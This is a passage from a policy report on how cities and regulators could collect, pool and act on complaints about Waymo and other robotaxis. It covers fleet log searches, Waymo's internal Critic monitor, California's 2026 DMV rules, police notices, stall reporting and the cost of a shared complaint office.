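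The research tests also cover far less driving than a fleet records. *SMc2f* describes a set of 1,000 logs of 15 seconds each, just over four hours in total. If each of the 3,871 cars that Waymo recalled in June 2026 drives ten hours a day, the fleet records about 9,000 times as much every day. Searches that combine many checks are slow, so an operator would probably start with a simple search, such as one for every crossing of a double yellow line, and run the detailed checks only on the results.

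The search can produce a failure rate, which a city can't calculate from complaints. Waymo can count how often its cars came up behind a stopped bus, including the times they waited. Suppose they crossed the line in 12 of 3,000 such encounters before a software update and in 45 of 3,000 afterward. The rate would have risen from 0.4% to 1.5%, and Waymo would have good reason to suspect the update.

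A fleet-wide search can also test a company's claim that an event was a fluke. In April 2024, cyclists in San Francisco filmed a Waymo crossing a double yellow line and driving against oncoming traffic for nearly two blocks, according to Government Technology's *Wrong-Way Waymo Avoided San Francisco Crash, Company Says*. Waymo said the car had moved over out of concern for the cyclists ahead of it (The Washington Times, 2024). heise's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* quotes the company as calling it a "one-off incident." The event may have been a one-off, but nobody outside Waymo could count how often its cars had done the same thing unfilmed.

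### Replaying the scene and testing a fix

Engineers can rerun the recorded scene with different software in the car. If they only replay the recording, the other drivers repeat what they did the first time. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video in which traffic doesn't react to the car. If the new software waited behind the bus, a recorded driver who had followed the Waymo around it might now drive straight through the Waymo. In a closed-loop simulation, where other drivers react to the car, that driver would brake. Engineers can also add an oncoming car, or a passenger who steps out in front of the bus, to see whether a harmless maneuver could have ended in a crash.

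The simulation's result depends on how the simulated people behave. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company modeled what each nearby road user would have done and estimated the severity of any collision. The paper acknowledges additional uncertainty about pedestrians and cyclists, so the simulated behavior of the passenger stepping off the bus is partly a guess.

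Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company updates its software after a bad event. A program called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs. Waymo generates better versions of the same maneuver and trains the driving software on them. It tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix, and releases the software only after a safety review. For major changes, Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

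The tests also have to cover the opposite mistake. A car trained never to pass a bus would wait behind one that had broken down, and the city would get complaints about stalled Waymos instead.

### Whether internal monitoring makes complaints redundant

If the Critic works well, Waymo might find the bus event without a resident's help. The company says the Critic examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week. BMW has a team working around the clock to analyze every fallback stop by its automated cars, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025).

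Internal monitoring detects stalls better than complaints do. During the December 2025 blackout, Waymo logged 1,593 stops while the city learned of 42 incidents. Waymo's own monitoring also detected a school-bus event from September 22, 2025, the same day as the Atlanta passing that led NHTSA to investigate. These may be separate events, because one description says the car stopped before driving around the bus and the other says it only slowed to 5 mph.

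But monitoring finds only what the company has defined as bad driving. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, says in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human would. A Critic that accepts this maneuver for trucks might also accept it for buses, even though passengers may be about to walk out in front of the bus. The log would then show an ordinary trip, and only the complaint would suggest a problem.

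Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework," but it builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying AI model, so the Critic isn't fully independent of the software it checks. If that model has a blind spot about buses, the car could make a mistake that the Critic misses and the simulator fails to reproduce. Waymo's engineers and a separate onboard safety check reduce this risk. A person on the sidewalk may also notice the mistake, because people have different blind spots from the model.

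Logs also record little about how the cars affect people outside them. Residents of Westchester, a Los Angeles neighborhood, complained that Waymos kept parking on their blocks at all hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). Each car may have parked legally, and the nuisance came from how many there were. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes several robotaxis that pulled over during severe weather in Austin in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The cars stopped because their software was designed to stop in bad weather, so checking whether they had followed the design would have found nothing wrong.

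Driving logs can also miss failures in the company's support. During the blackout, a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, which driving logs wouldn't show. Waymo's phone records might, but an engineer studying how the cars handled dark signals would have little reason to check them.

Even complaints about events the company already knows of are useful, because they test the monitoring. Suppose Waymo confirms 50 complaints about one failure mode and finds that the Critic had already flagged 35 of them. The Critic then catches about 70% of the failures that residents report. If it flagged 700 such failures in all, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total:

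> 700 × 50 ÷ 35 = 1,000

The Critic would have missed about 300 failures. With only 50 complaints, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The estimate of 300 failures is also probably too low, because residents and software both tend to catch the most obvious ones. To get a similar check without complaints, Waymo would have to pay people to watch a random sample of trips.

### Ways to reach the company

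Passengers can report problems most easily because they can talk to Waymo's support team from inside the car, and the company already knows which trip they are on. A bystander's complaint has to go through the matching process first. Webb and Smith wrote in 2020 that Waymo's field safety program also accepted concerns from the public, employees and suppliers. On-call engineers reviewed urgent issues at any hour and could take all or part of the fleet off the road. A committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams decided what to do about the rest. In 2026 Waymo wrote that the Critic and feedback from riders and communities help it find driving that needs improvement.

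Police can sometimes complain to the company through the car. When officers in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, a company employee apologized over the car's speaker and promised to look into it, Bindley reports. Dispatchers and firefighters have a hotline. San Francisco's traffic management center also calls Waymo about stalled cars. Those calls have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, with no downward trend, according to Wilkins.

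Residents who call 311 depend on city staff to pass the complaint along. San Francisco allows five business days just to review a report, so Waymo may not hear about an incident involving a bus on Tuesday until the following week. The delay doesn't matter if the company still has the full recording, but if it has deleted the video, it may no longer be able to tell whether the complaint was accurate.

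### What Waymo changed after complaints

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the blackout, described the remote confirmations behind the delays as a precaution from when the company's service was much smaller. The company said it was giving the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and that it would improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded that "we did not perform well" and said the company now keeps a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo has also said it is developing better ways for its staff to work with transit employees.

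There is little evidence yet that these changes are enough. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Waymos worsened the traffic jam on July 4, 2026, and that the mayor contacted the state about what could be done. Holiday traffic caused that jam, so the software update for dark signals may work as intended and still not have helped that night. The title of an April 2026 article, *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, sums up what crews thought a few months after the blackout. Neither the crews' impressions nor Waymo's list of improvements measures whether the cars now perform better.

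Waymo has offered only one figure. It told CNN that it had cut the emergency calls its staff make about passengers by more than 50%, according to SFist. In some of these calls, staff had asked responders to check on passengers who didn't get out at the end of a ride, and responders sometimes found them drunk and asleep.

Waymo gave no starting number and no dates, so outsiders can't check the claim. The company also decides when its staff call, so it could halve the number of calls by telling them to wait longer. Waiting would spare ambulance crews some wasted trips to sleeping passengers, but it could be deadly for a passenger who had had a stroke. The figure also leaves out calls from bystanders and police about stalled cars, which a complaint line is more likely to reflect.

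### Reasons to answer and reasons to stay quiet

Confirming a complaint creates a record that can hurt the company in court. Jenifer Hanki, who sued Waymo over the door that opened into her bike lane, argues that its "Safe Exit" system failed, according to Hoodline (2026). If Waymo had confirmed earlier complaints about doors and bike lanes, her lawyers could use those confirmations to argue that it knew of the danger. When asked about newer complaints from cyclists, the company replied that "pick-up and drop-off is a complex challenge," which neither confirms nor denies any particular event. Ignoring complaints also carries a legal risk, because an unanswered complaint can show that the company had been warned.

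Companies also prefer to keep operating data private. San Francisco officials criticized Waymo and Cruise for this in 2023, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). NHTSA asked Waymo in its school-zone inquiry, as in the school-bus case, how the company had first learned of each incident, but the public copy of Waymo's reply includes only the questions, not the answers.

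Video raises a more legitimate concern, since the cars film everyone they pass. *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) reports that most hit-and-runs involving Waymos in metro Phoenix go unsolved and that police repeatedly request footage they never receive. Waymo cites privacy and says it generally requires a warrant or court order. Yet *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that the company itself disabled a car and alerted police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it.

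Privacy is a good reason not to hand over video, but it doesn't prevent a company from answering a complaint. Waymo could tell the city that the car crossed the line for six seconds and that it had found 14 similar events, without identifying anyone. It could also publish totals like these invented ones:

| Result of the company's check | Complaints |
|---|---|
| No matching car found | 50 |
| The log contradicts the complaint | 30 |
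| It happened, but the company considers it acceptable | 70 |
| A failure the company already knew about | 35 |
| A failure the company had missed | 15 |
| Total | 200 |

A city would learn from this that one in five of the complaints Waymo could match to a car conflicted with the log. That would help it decide how many reports to wait for before investigating. The city could also challenge the company about the 70 events in the third row, where the bus complaint might well end up.

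Waymo has benefited from voluntarily publishing its driverless mileage, which allowed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to make a favorable comparison with human drivers. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can tell how often their cars crash per mile, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo also disclosed more about how its AI works after its cars had killed pets. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes the disclosure as an attempt to build trust.

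Complaint totals are harder to publish because they look bad even when the company is doing well. Waymo's crash record looked good when measured against mileage, but the table above would produce headlines about 50 confirmed failures. The first operator to publish would also look worse than a rival that had checked no complaints and so had none to report.

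## How cities and regulators collect, pool and act on reports

San Francisco can't order a robotaxi operator to do anything about a stalled car, even though the city may hear about it within minutes. The California DMV can restrict the operator's whole fleet, but it may not learn that a robotaxi blocked a bus unless someone tells the agency.

| Body | What reaches it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
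| San Francisco | 311 and 911 calls, fire and transit records | Fine parked cars; issue police notices since July 2026 |
| Austin | 311 requests, police and fire reports | Fine parked cars; pass complaints to operators |
| California DMV | Crash, mileage and stall reports, police notices, public complaints | Demand information; restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Stoppage and trip data, public comments | Approve or limit paid passenger service |
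| Texas DMV | Companies' applications, information from cities | Investigate; suspend or revoke an authorization |
| NHTSA | Crash reports, consumer complaints, press stories | Investigate; seek a recall |

### Cities without power over the fleet

San Francisco uses its records mainly to persuade. On December 18, 2025, SFMTA (2025) wrote to the DMV that driverless cars often pulled around police and traffic control officers who were trying to close a lane, and that motorcycle officers escorting dignitaries had resorted to stopping directly in front of the cars, one officer per car, to keep them still. On November 30, 2026, 347 days later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for two defects, one of which was that they failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

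The match is close even under a narrow definition of the failure. (San Francisco's 2023 list of new problems included only the opposite mistake, in which a car misunderstood an officer and blocked traffic.) But the letter didn't name a company or give dates or places, and SFMTA said the events were difficult to document. Waymo could not have found them in its logs from that description. Nobody has shown that the letter influenced the recall.

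Austin has less power to act on complaints because, under Texas law, a city "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" on how automated vehicles operate, according to the City of Austin. Operators have given the city an open line of communication for passing on complaints, but any change depends on the company agreeing to it. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, the company declined.

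Until recently, Texas had no agency to appeal to either. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, puts the Texas DMV in charge of authorizing cars that need no human driver and setting safety, insurance and operating standards for them. The DMV can investigate a company and suspend or revoke its authorization. Austin's summary of the law mentions no duty to collect complaints or count stalls, so the city's dashboard may remain the best public record of minor failures there.

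Both cities can still fine illegally parked cars. San Francisco has given Waymo about 8,300 tickets since January 2025. They cost the company nearly $1 million, according to Gazetteer SF, or about $120 each. For a company of Waymo's size, the publicity is probably a stronger incentive than the fines.

San Diego is starting without records of its own on robotaxis. The CPUC approved Waymo's service there in August 2026 (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). A month later, the city council called for more safeguards (Trevellyan 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). By November, after an incident at a trolley station, local transportation officials wanted more control over the cars (Murga 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). San Francisco has years of records about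 the same company's cars, but no system exists for passing them on.

### From a complaint to a question

Under rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, the California DMV can send a company a "Preliminary Information Notice" after a credible report from a public agency or a member of the public, or after a post on a public website. It can then demand video, the software version, a list of every incident of the same type, and an account of what the company has done to prevent a repeat. If a resident complained that a Waymo had crossed a double yellow line to pass a city bus, the DMV could require Waymo to search for similar incidents across its fleet, which only Waymo can do.

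This is the strongest link between a complaint and an answer in any of the rules, but it has gaps. The company must reply within a "reasonable time", which the DMV can shorten if it suspects an imminent hazard. If the company doesn't reply, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit after 30 days' written notice. But the DMV doesn't have to ask a question, however many credible reports it receives, or tell the city what it learned.

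The DMV seems to want fewer routine reports and more targeted questions. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped reports of "disengagements" (each time the automated system switched off) because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The DMV also dropped a plan to make truck operators list all their routes, and it counts information requests among the controls it will use instead. This approach depends on the DMV hearing about the right incidents, and cities could help with that.

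### Police notices

Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. During a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company employee. The company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

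A notice contains nearly everything a 311 complaint tends to lack. The officer has to record the license plate, the date, time and place, and the law the car allegedly broke. The officer also has to confirm that the automated system was driving. The operator can then find the event in its logs within minutes. But the officer has to see the violation, so a bus driver who sees a robotaxi run a red light can't issue a notice, nor can a resident who films it.

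After a traffic stop, the DMV also depends on the company to forward the notice. A city that wants to know whether every notice arrived has to keep its own copies and compare them with those the DMV received.

SFMTA predicted in its December letter that officers would seldom use the system. Officers can ticket a human driver mostly by checking boxes on a handheld device, but the draft notice relied on a written narrative that might mean a trip back to the station. The state collects the companies' permit fees, while cities have to pay for any new software and staff time. No count of the notices issued since July appears to be public, so the prediction remains untested. A low count could mean either that the cars obey the law or that the form takes too long. A city could distinguish between these explanations by checking how often officers describe a robotaxi's violation in other records without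 issuing a notice.

### The 30-second hotline

The new rules also require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on the road. Whoever answers must know the car's situation, and the company must have staff who can immobilize it, move it as directed, or let a responder move it. Officials can send an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out.

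SFMTA told the CPUC that during a fire in the December 2025 blackout, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area around Grant Avenue. A Waymo then blocked a fire unit on its way there. Dispatchers called the company at 5:43, and one was still on hold at 5:53. The new rules would have required the company to answer within 30 seconds. The two-minute rule might have helped less, because a car that has stalled across a street can't follow an instruction to leave.

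The main concern with a stalled car is how soon someone comes to move it. San Francisco has waited as long as 90 minutes. SFMTA asked the DMV to set a time limit, arguing that firefighters and police shouldn't serve as "valets for disabled AVs", but the deployment rules don't include a limit.

Companies certify in their permit applications that they will meet the 30-second limit for answering calls. SFMTA wanted them to report each month how many calls they answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, but the DMV didn't adopt that proposal. A 911 center can time its own calls to the companies, as San Francisco's did during the blackout. If every center in the state shared these times with the DMV, it could check compliance without data from the companies.

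### Counting stalls

Operators must now send the DMV quarterly reports on what it calls immobilizations, starting with July through September 2026. For each one, they give the number of minutes the car was stopped, how they tried to move it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. With the durations, researchers could finally estimate what share of long stalls residents report.

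The definition of an immobilization leaves out most stoppages. According to the California State Assembly, a stop counts only if it happens in an active travel lane and someone then has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. At most about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout would qualify. A car that waited half an hour for a remote assistant and then drove off by itself would not count. SFMTA had warned about this in its comments on the draft.

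SFMTA also doubts that companies can judge when their cars are in the way. In one recent case, driverless cars came too close to an emergency scene, and the company said they couldn't move because responders were too close to them. Fire department records could show which incidents of blocked engines are missing from a company's file, but only if the city can see the file, and the rule doesn't require the DMV to publish it.

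Reports of hard braking would be the closest thing to near-miss reports. Companies have to file them only for cars on testing permits, and only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. San Francisco has almost no streets with limits that high apart from freeways, so the rule will produce very little information about the city where residents have been complaining the longest.

### Restricting part of a fleet

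Until 2026 the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to ask Cruise to cut its fleet voluntarily. It can now order such a cut, or bar a company from operating on certain roads, in certain areas or at certain hours. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, the restriction takes effect at once. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

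On November 17, 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The company then stopped using freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Austin had no power to impose this restriction itself, but got it because California had acted and the cars share their software.

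The failure had already led to the June recall, and Waymo had notified state and federal regulators at the time (eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). The November 30 recall again covered cars that entered closed freeway lanes. It isn't clear whether a complaint played any part in the ban. A week before the ban, someone filmed a Waymo on Interstate 280 trying to get around highway patrol cars (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*), but the order's stated cause was different.

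Narrower restrictions make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, and complaints are usually weak evidence. A restriction is worth imposing if

> probability that the fault is real × harm prevented > cost of the restriction

Suppose a suspected fault, if real, would do $10 million of harm before the company fixed it. Suspending the whole fleet until then would cost $8 million, and a freeway ban would cost $1 million. If both measures would prevent the harm, the DMV would have to be at least 80% sure the fault was real to justify the suspension but only 10% sure to justify the ban.

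When deciding whether to lift a restriction, the DMV relies on the company's data about how the company fixed the problem. Outside reports would be a useful check on that data, as the school districts' camera recordings were after Waymo's fix for its school-bus problem.

### The dispute over stoppage data

California's other regulator, the CPUC, collects data on stoppages that end without a retrieval, but cities can't see the details. Waymo volunteered its totals for the blackout but claimed confidentiality for the rest, so San Francisco doesn't know how long each car was stopped or how close it was to a fire station or a bus line.

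Companies have understandable reasons to keep some operating data from competitors. For example, a map of every trip would show where demand is strongest. A list of cars that blocked a public street for more than two minutes would reveal much less, and anyone standing there could have seen them. San Francisco therefore has a stronger case for disclosure of stoppages than of trips or prices.

In a rulemaking that the CPUC opened in August 2025, SFMTA has asked the commission to adopt a "confidentiality matrix", a list of which types of data are public by default. Without one, the city expects to argue over confidentiality separately for each filing. It points out that ride-hailing companies have been litigating similar claims for more than a decade. No ruling on the request is publicly known.

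SFMTA also told the CPUC that companies cooperate best with cities while a permit decision is pending. If that is right, the CPUC gave up some of its leverage when it approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026 with the rulemaking still open. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority has proposed a five-stage system that would preserve that leverage, because an operator would nearly always have another decision ahead. Under the plan, described on the agency's website, an operator would earn a larger fleet, area or schedule by meeting benchmarks for measures including unplanned stops and interference with emergency crews. After a setback, it could drop back a stage instead of losing its permit.

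Such benchmarks should use the operator's own stoppage data, with complaints used to check that data. If a company's expansion depended directly on how many complaints it received, its opponents would have a reason to file more and the company would have a reason to make complaining harder.

### What pooling would add

Cities can pool complaints without any new authority over the cars. They would first need a common record, with the same fields and the same descriptions of failure modes. Austin files a blocked fire engine as a "near miss", so adding its near misses to another city's would produce a meaningless total. Older entries would need recoding, which would take a few days for Austin's 230 or so.

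Someone would then have to merge reports of the same event, including any that went to state or federal agencies. The license plate on a police notice would help, because staff could link vaguer complaints about the same corner to that vehicle.

The main benefit is speed. Suppose a software fault causes three failures a week in each of ten cities, and people report about 3% of them. Each city then gets about 0.1 correct reports a week. Suppose each also gets one mistaken report of the same kind a year, or about 0.02 a week. If staff check the counts every four weeks, their chances are as follows.

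| | One city alone | Ten cities pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reports in four weeks, with the fault | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| Chance of three or more, with the fault | 1% | 86% |
| Chance of three or more from mistakes alone | Under 0.01% | 5% |
| Chance of four or more, with the fault | 0.2% | 71% |
| Chance of four or more from mistakes alone | Under 0.01% | 1% |

A single city would almost never notice this fault, but the pool would probably notice it at the first check. The pool would also get more false alarms than a single city. If it tracked 20 failure modes, a threshold of three would lead to about 12 needless questions a year, and a threshold of four to about two. With a threshold of four, the pool would still catch the fault most of the time.

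These figures depend on reports arriving independently, but a widely shared video could prompt complaints in all ten cities in the same week. Pooling also doesn't help detect a fault triggered only by one badly marked ramp, so each city would still have to monitor its own streets.

### Mileage by city

Pooled reports need to be compared with how much each fleet drives in each city. Otherwise, a rise in reports caused by more driving will look like a fault. California's new rules require quarterly mileage for every car, but only as a statewide total. SFMTA asked for totals by county and large city, and the DMV declined without explanation in its draft.

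The AV Safety Data Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to publish their mileage, unplanned stops and obstructions of emergency vehicles. A House subcommittee considered it on January 13, 2026, according to SFCTA. The bill would cover data that NHTSA has chosen to leave out of its crash-reporting order.

Operators could object that they already report too much. Covington, a law firm, notes that California's new requirements overlap with federal, state and local ones. The objection is fair for stalls, which companies may now have to report to both the DMV and the CPUC under different definitions. One file listing how long each stop lasted and how it ended would serve both agencies. California already avoids duplicate crash reports by accepting a copy of the federal one, which companies must keep filing with the state even if NHTSA rescinds its order. Reporting mileage by city would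 add little work because operators know where their cars have been. Waymo already publishes its cumulative miles by small map cell.

### Questions, deadlines and published answers

When reports of a failure mode reached the threshold, the pool would send the operator the times, places and license plates it had, and ask whether the events happened, how many similar ones the operator had found, and whether it planned a fix. A single report of a car near an open trench or a child would be enough to prompt these questions.

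Ten business days would be a reasonable deadline for most questions, and three days for questions about behavior that could seriously injure someone. Companies must already forward police notices within one to three days, although forwarding a form is easier than searching a fleet's logs. A company that needed longer could give a partial answer and a date for the rest.

In California, the pool could refer an unanswered question to the DMV, which could issue its own notice and eventually restrict the permit. Texas cities could refer such a question to the Texas DMV but couldn't compel a reply. Their main way to put pressure on the company would be to publish that it hadn't answered.

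Publishing unverified complaints can harm a company that did nothing wrong. Austin warns that its entries are unvalidated, but few people who see only the total will read the warning. The pool could publish each reported incident promptly, marked as unverified, but hold back comparisons between companies until it had their answers and mileage. It should then publish the result of each check, including cases where the company's log contradicted the complaint.

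An organized campaign could flood the pool with complaints, but it would have trouble faking a failure. The threshold would count events instead of messages, so 200 emails about one stalled car would count as one event. The operator would answer reports of invented events with "no matching car", and publishing those answers would expose the pattern. The main burden would be the staff time needed to handle the complaints. Requiring a street and an approximate time would screen out form letters, but it would also exclude some honest complaints from people who didn't note the details.

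The pool could replace each complainant's name with a code, which would still identify repeat complaints, and the city could keep the contact details. Passengers need protection too, because an exact time and address could reveal that someone took a robotaxi to a clinic. The public version could give only the block and the hour, while the operator and the regulator receive the full record.

Operators may answer cautiously for fear of lawsuits. Legislators could bar their answers as evidence in court, but an injured cyclist might then lose proof that the operator knew of the danger. A narrower protection would cover only the operator's analysis of the cause and leave the facts of each event available to both sides.

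### Who would run it and what it would cost

The DMV seems the natural host in California because it receives the mileage data and can compel companies to answer, but a statewide pool would leave out Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta, where the same software drives. The DMV also approves the permits, so a pattern of complaints it had missed would embarrass it. NHTSA covers the whole country, but it has declined to require reports of near misses and has shown little interest in obstructions that cause no crash.

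A small independent office, perhaps at a university, is the more practical choice. Several cities would fund it and keep collecting reports, and the office would merge the reports and question the companies. State regulators would agree to back its questions and would decide on restrictions. Aviation divides the work in a similar way, with NASA collecting voluntary safety reports and the FAA regulating the airlines.

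British law also separates safety learning from punishment, but keeps both within government. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to monitor how authorized self-driving vehicles perform and to report on it every year. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

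The workload would be modest. San Francisco had six reported incidents on an ordinary Saturday, a rate of about 2,200 a year. If ten cities together had 10,000 incidents a year, and each incident took 20 minutes to code and merge, the work would occupy two full-time employees. Adding an analyst, a programmer and a manager would bring the staff to five. At $200,000 a year per person for pay and overhead, the office would cost about $1 million a year. This rough estimate excludes the time operators would spend on answers.

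Current permit fees would not cover the office's cost. California charges $3,275 to apply for a deployment permit, so the state would need about 300 applications a year, and only a handful of companies have ever held such a permit. A charge per mile would be more realistic. Waymo drove about 29 million driverless miles in the Bay Area in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a charge of 1.7 cents a mile there would pay for the office and add about nine cents to a five-mile trip. Legislators would probably have to approve it.

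City staff would still have to do some of the work. If firefighters had to fill out a second form after every blocked call, they would probably skip it on the busiest nights. The office should instead take copies of what cities already record, such as dispatch logs, transit delays and 311 tickets, and code them itself. After an emergency, it could also fill gaps from phone records and radio recordings.
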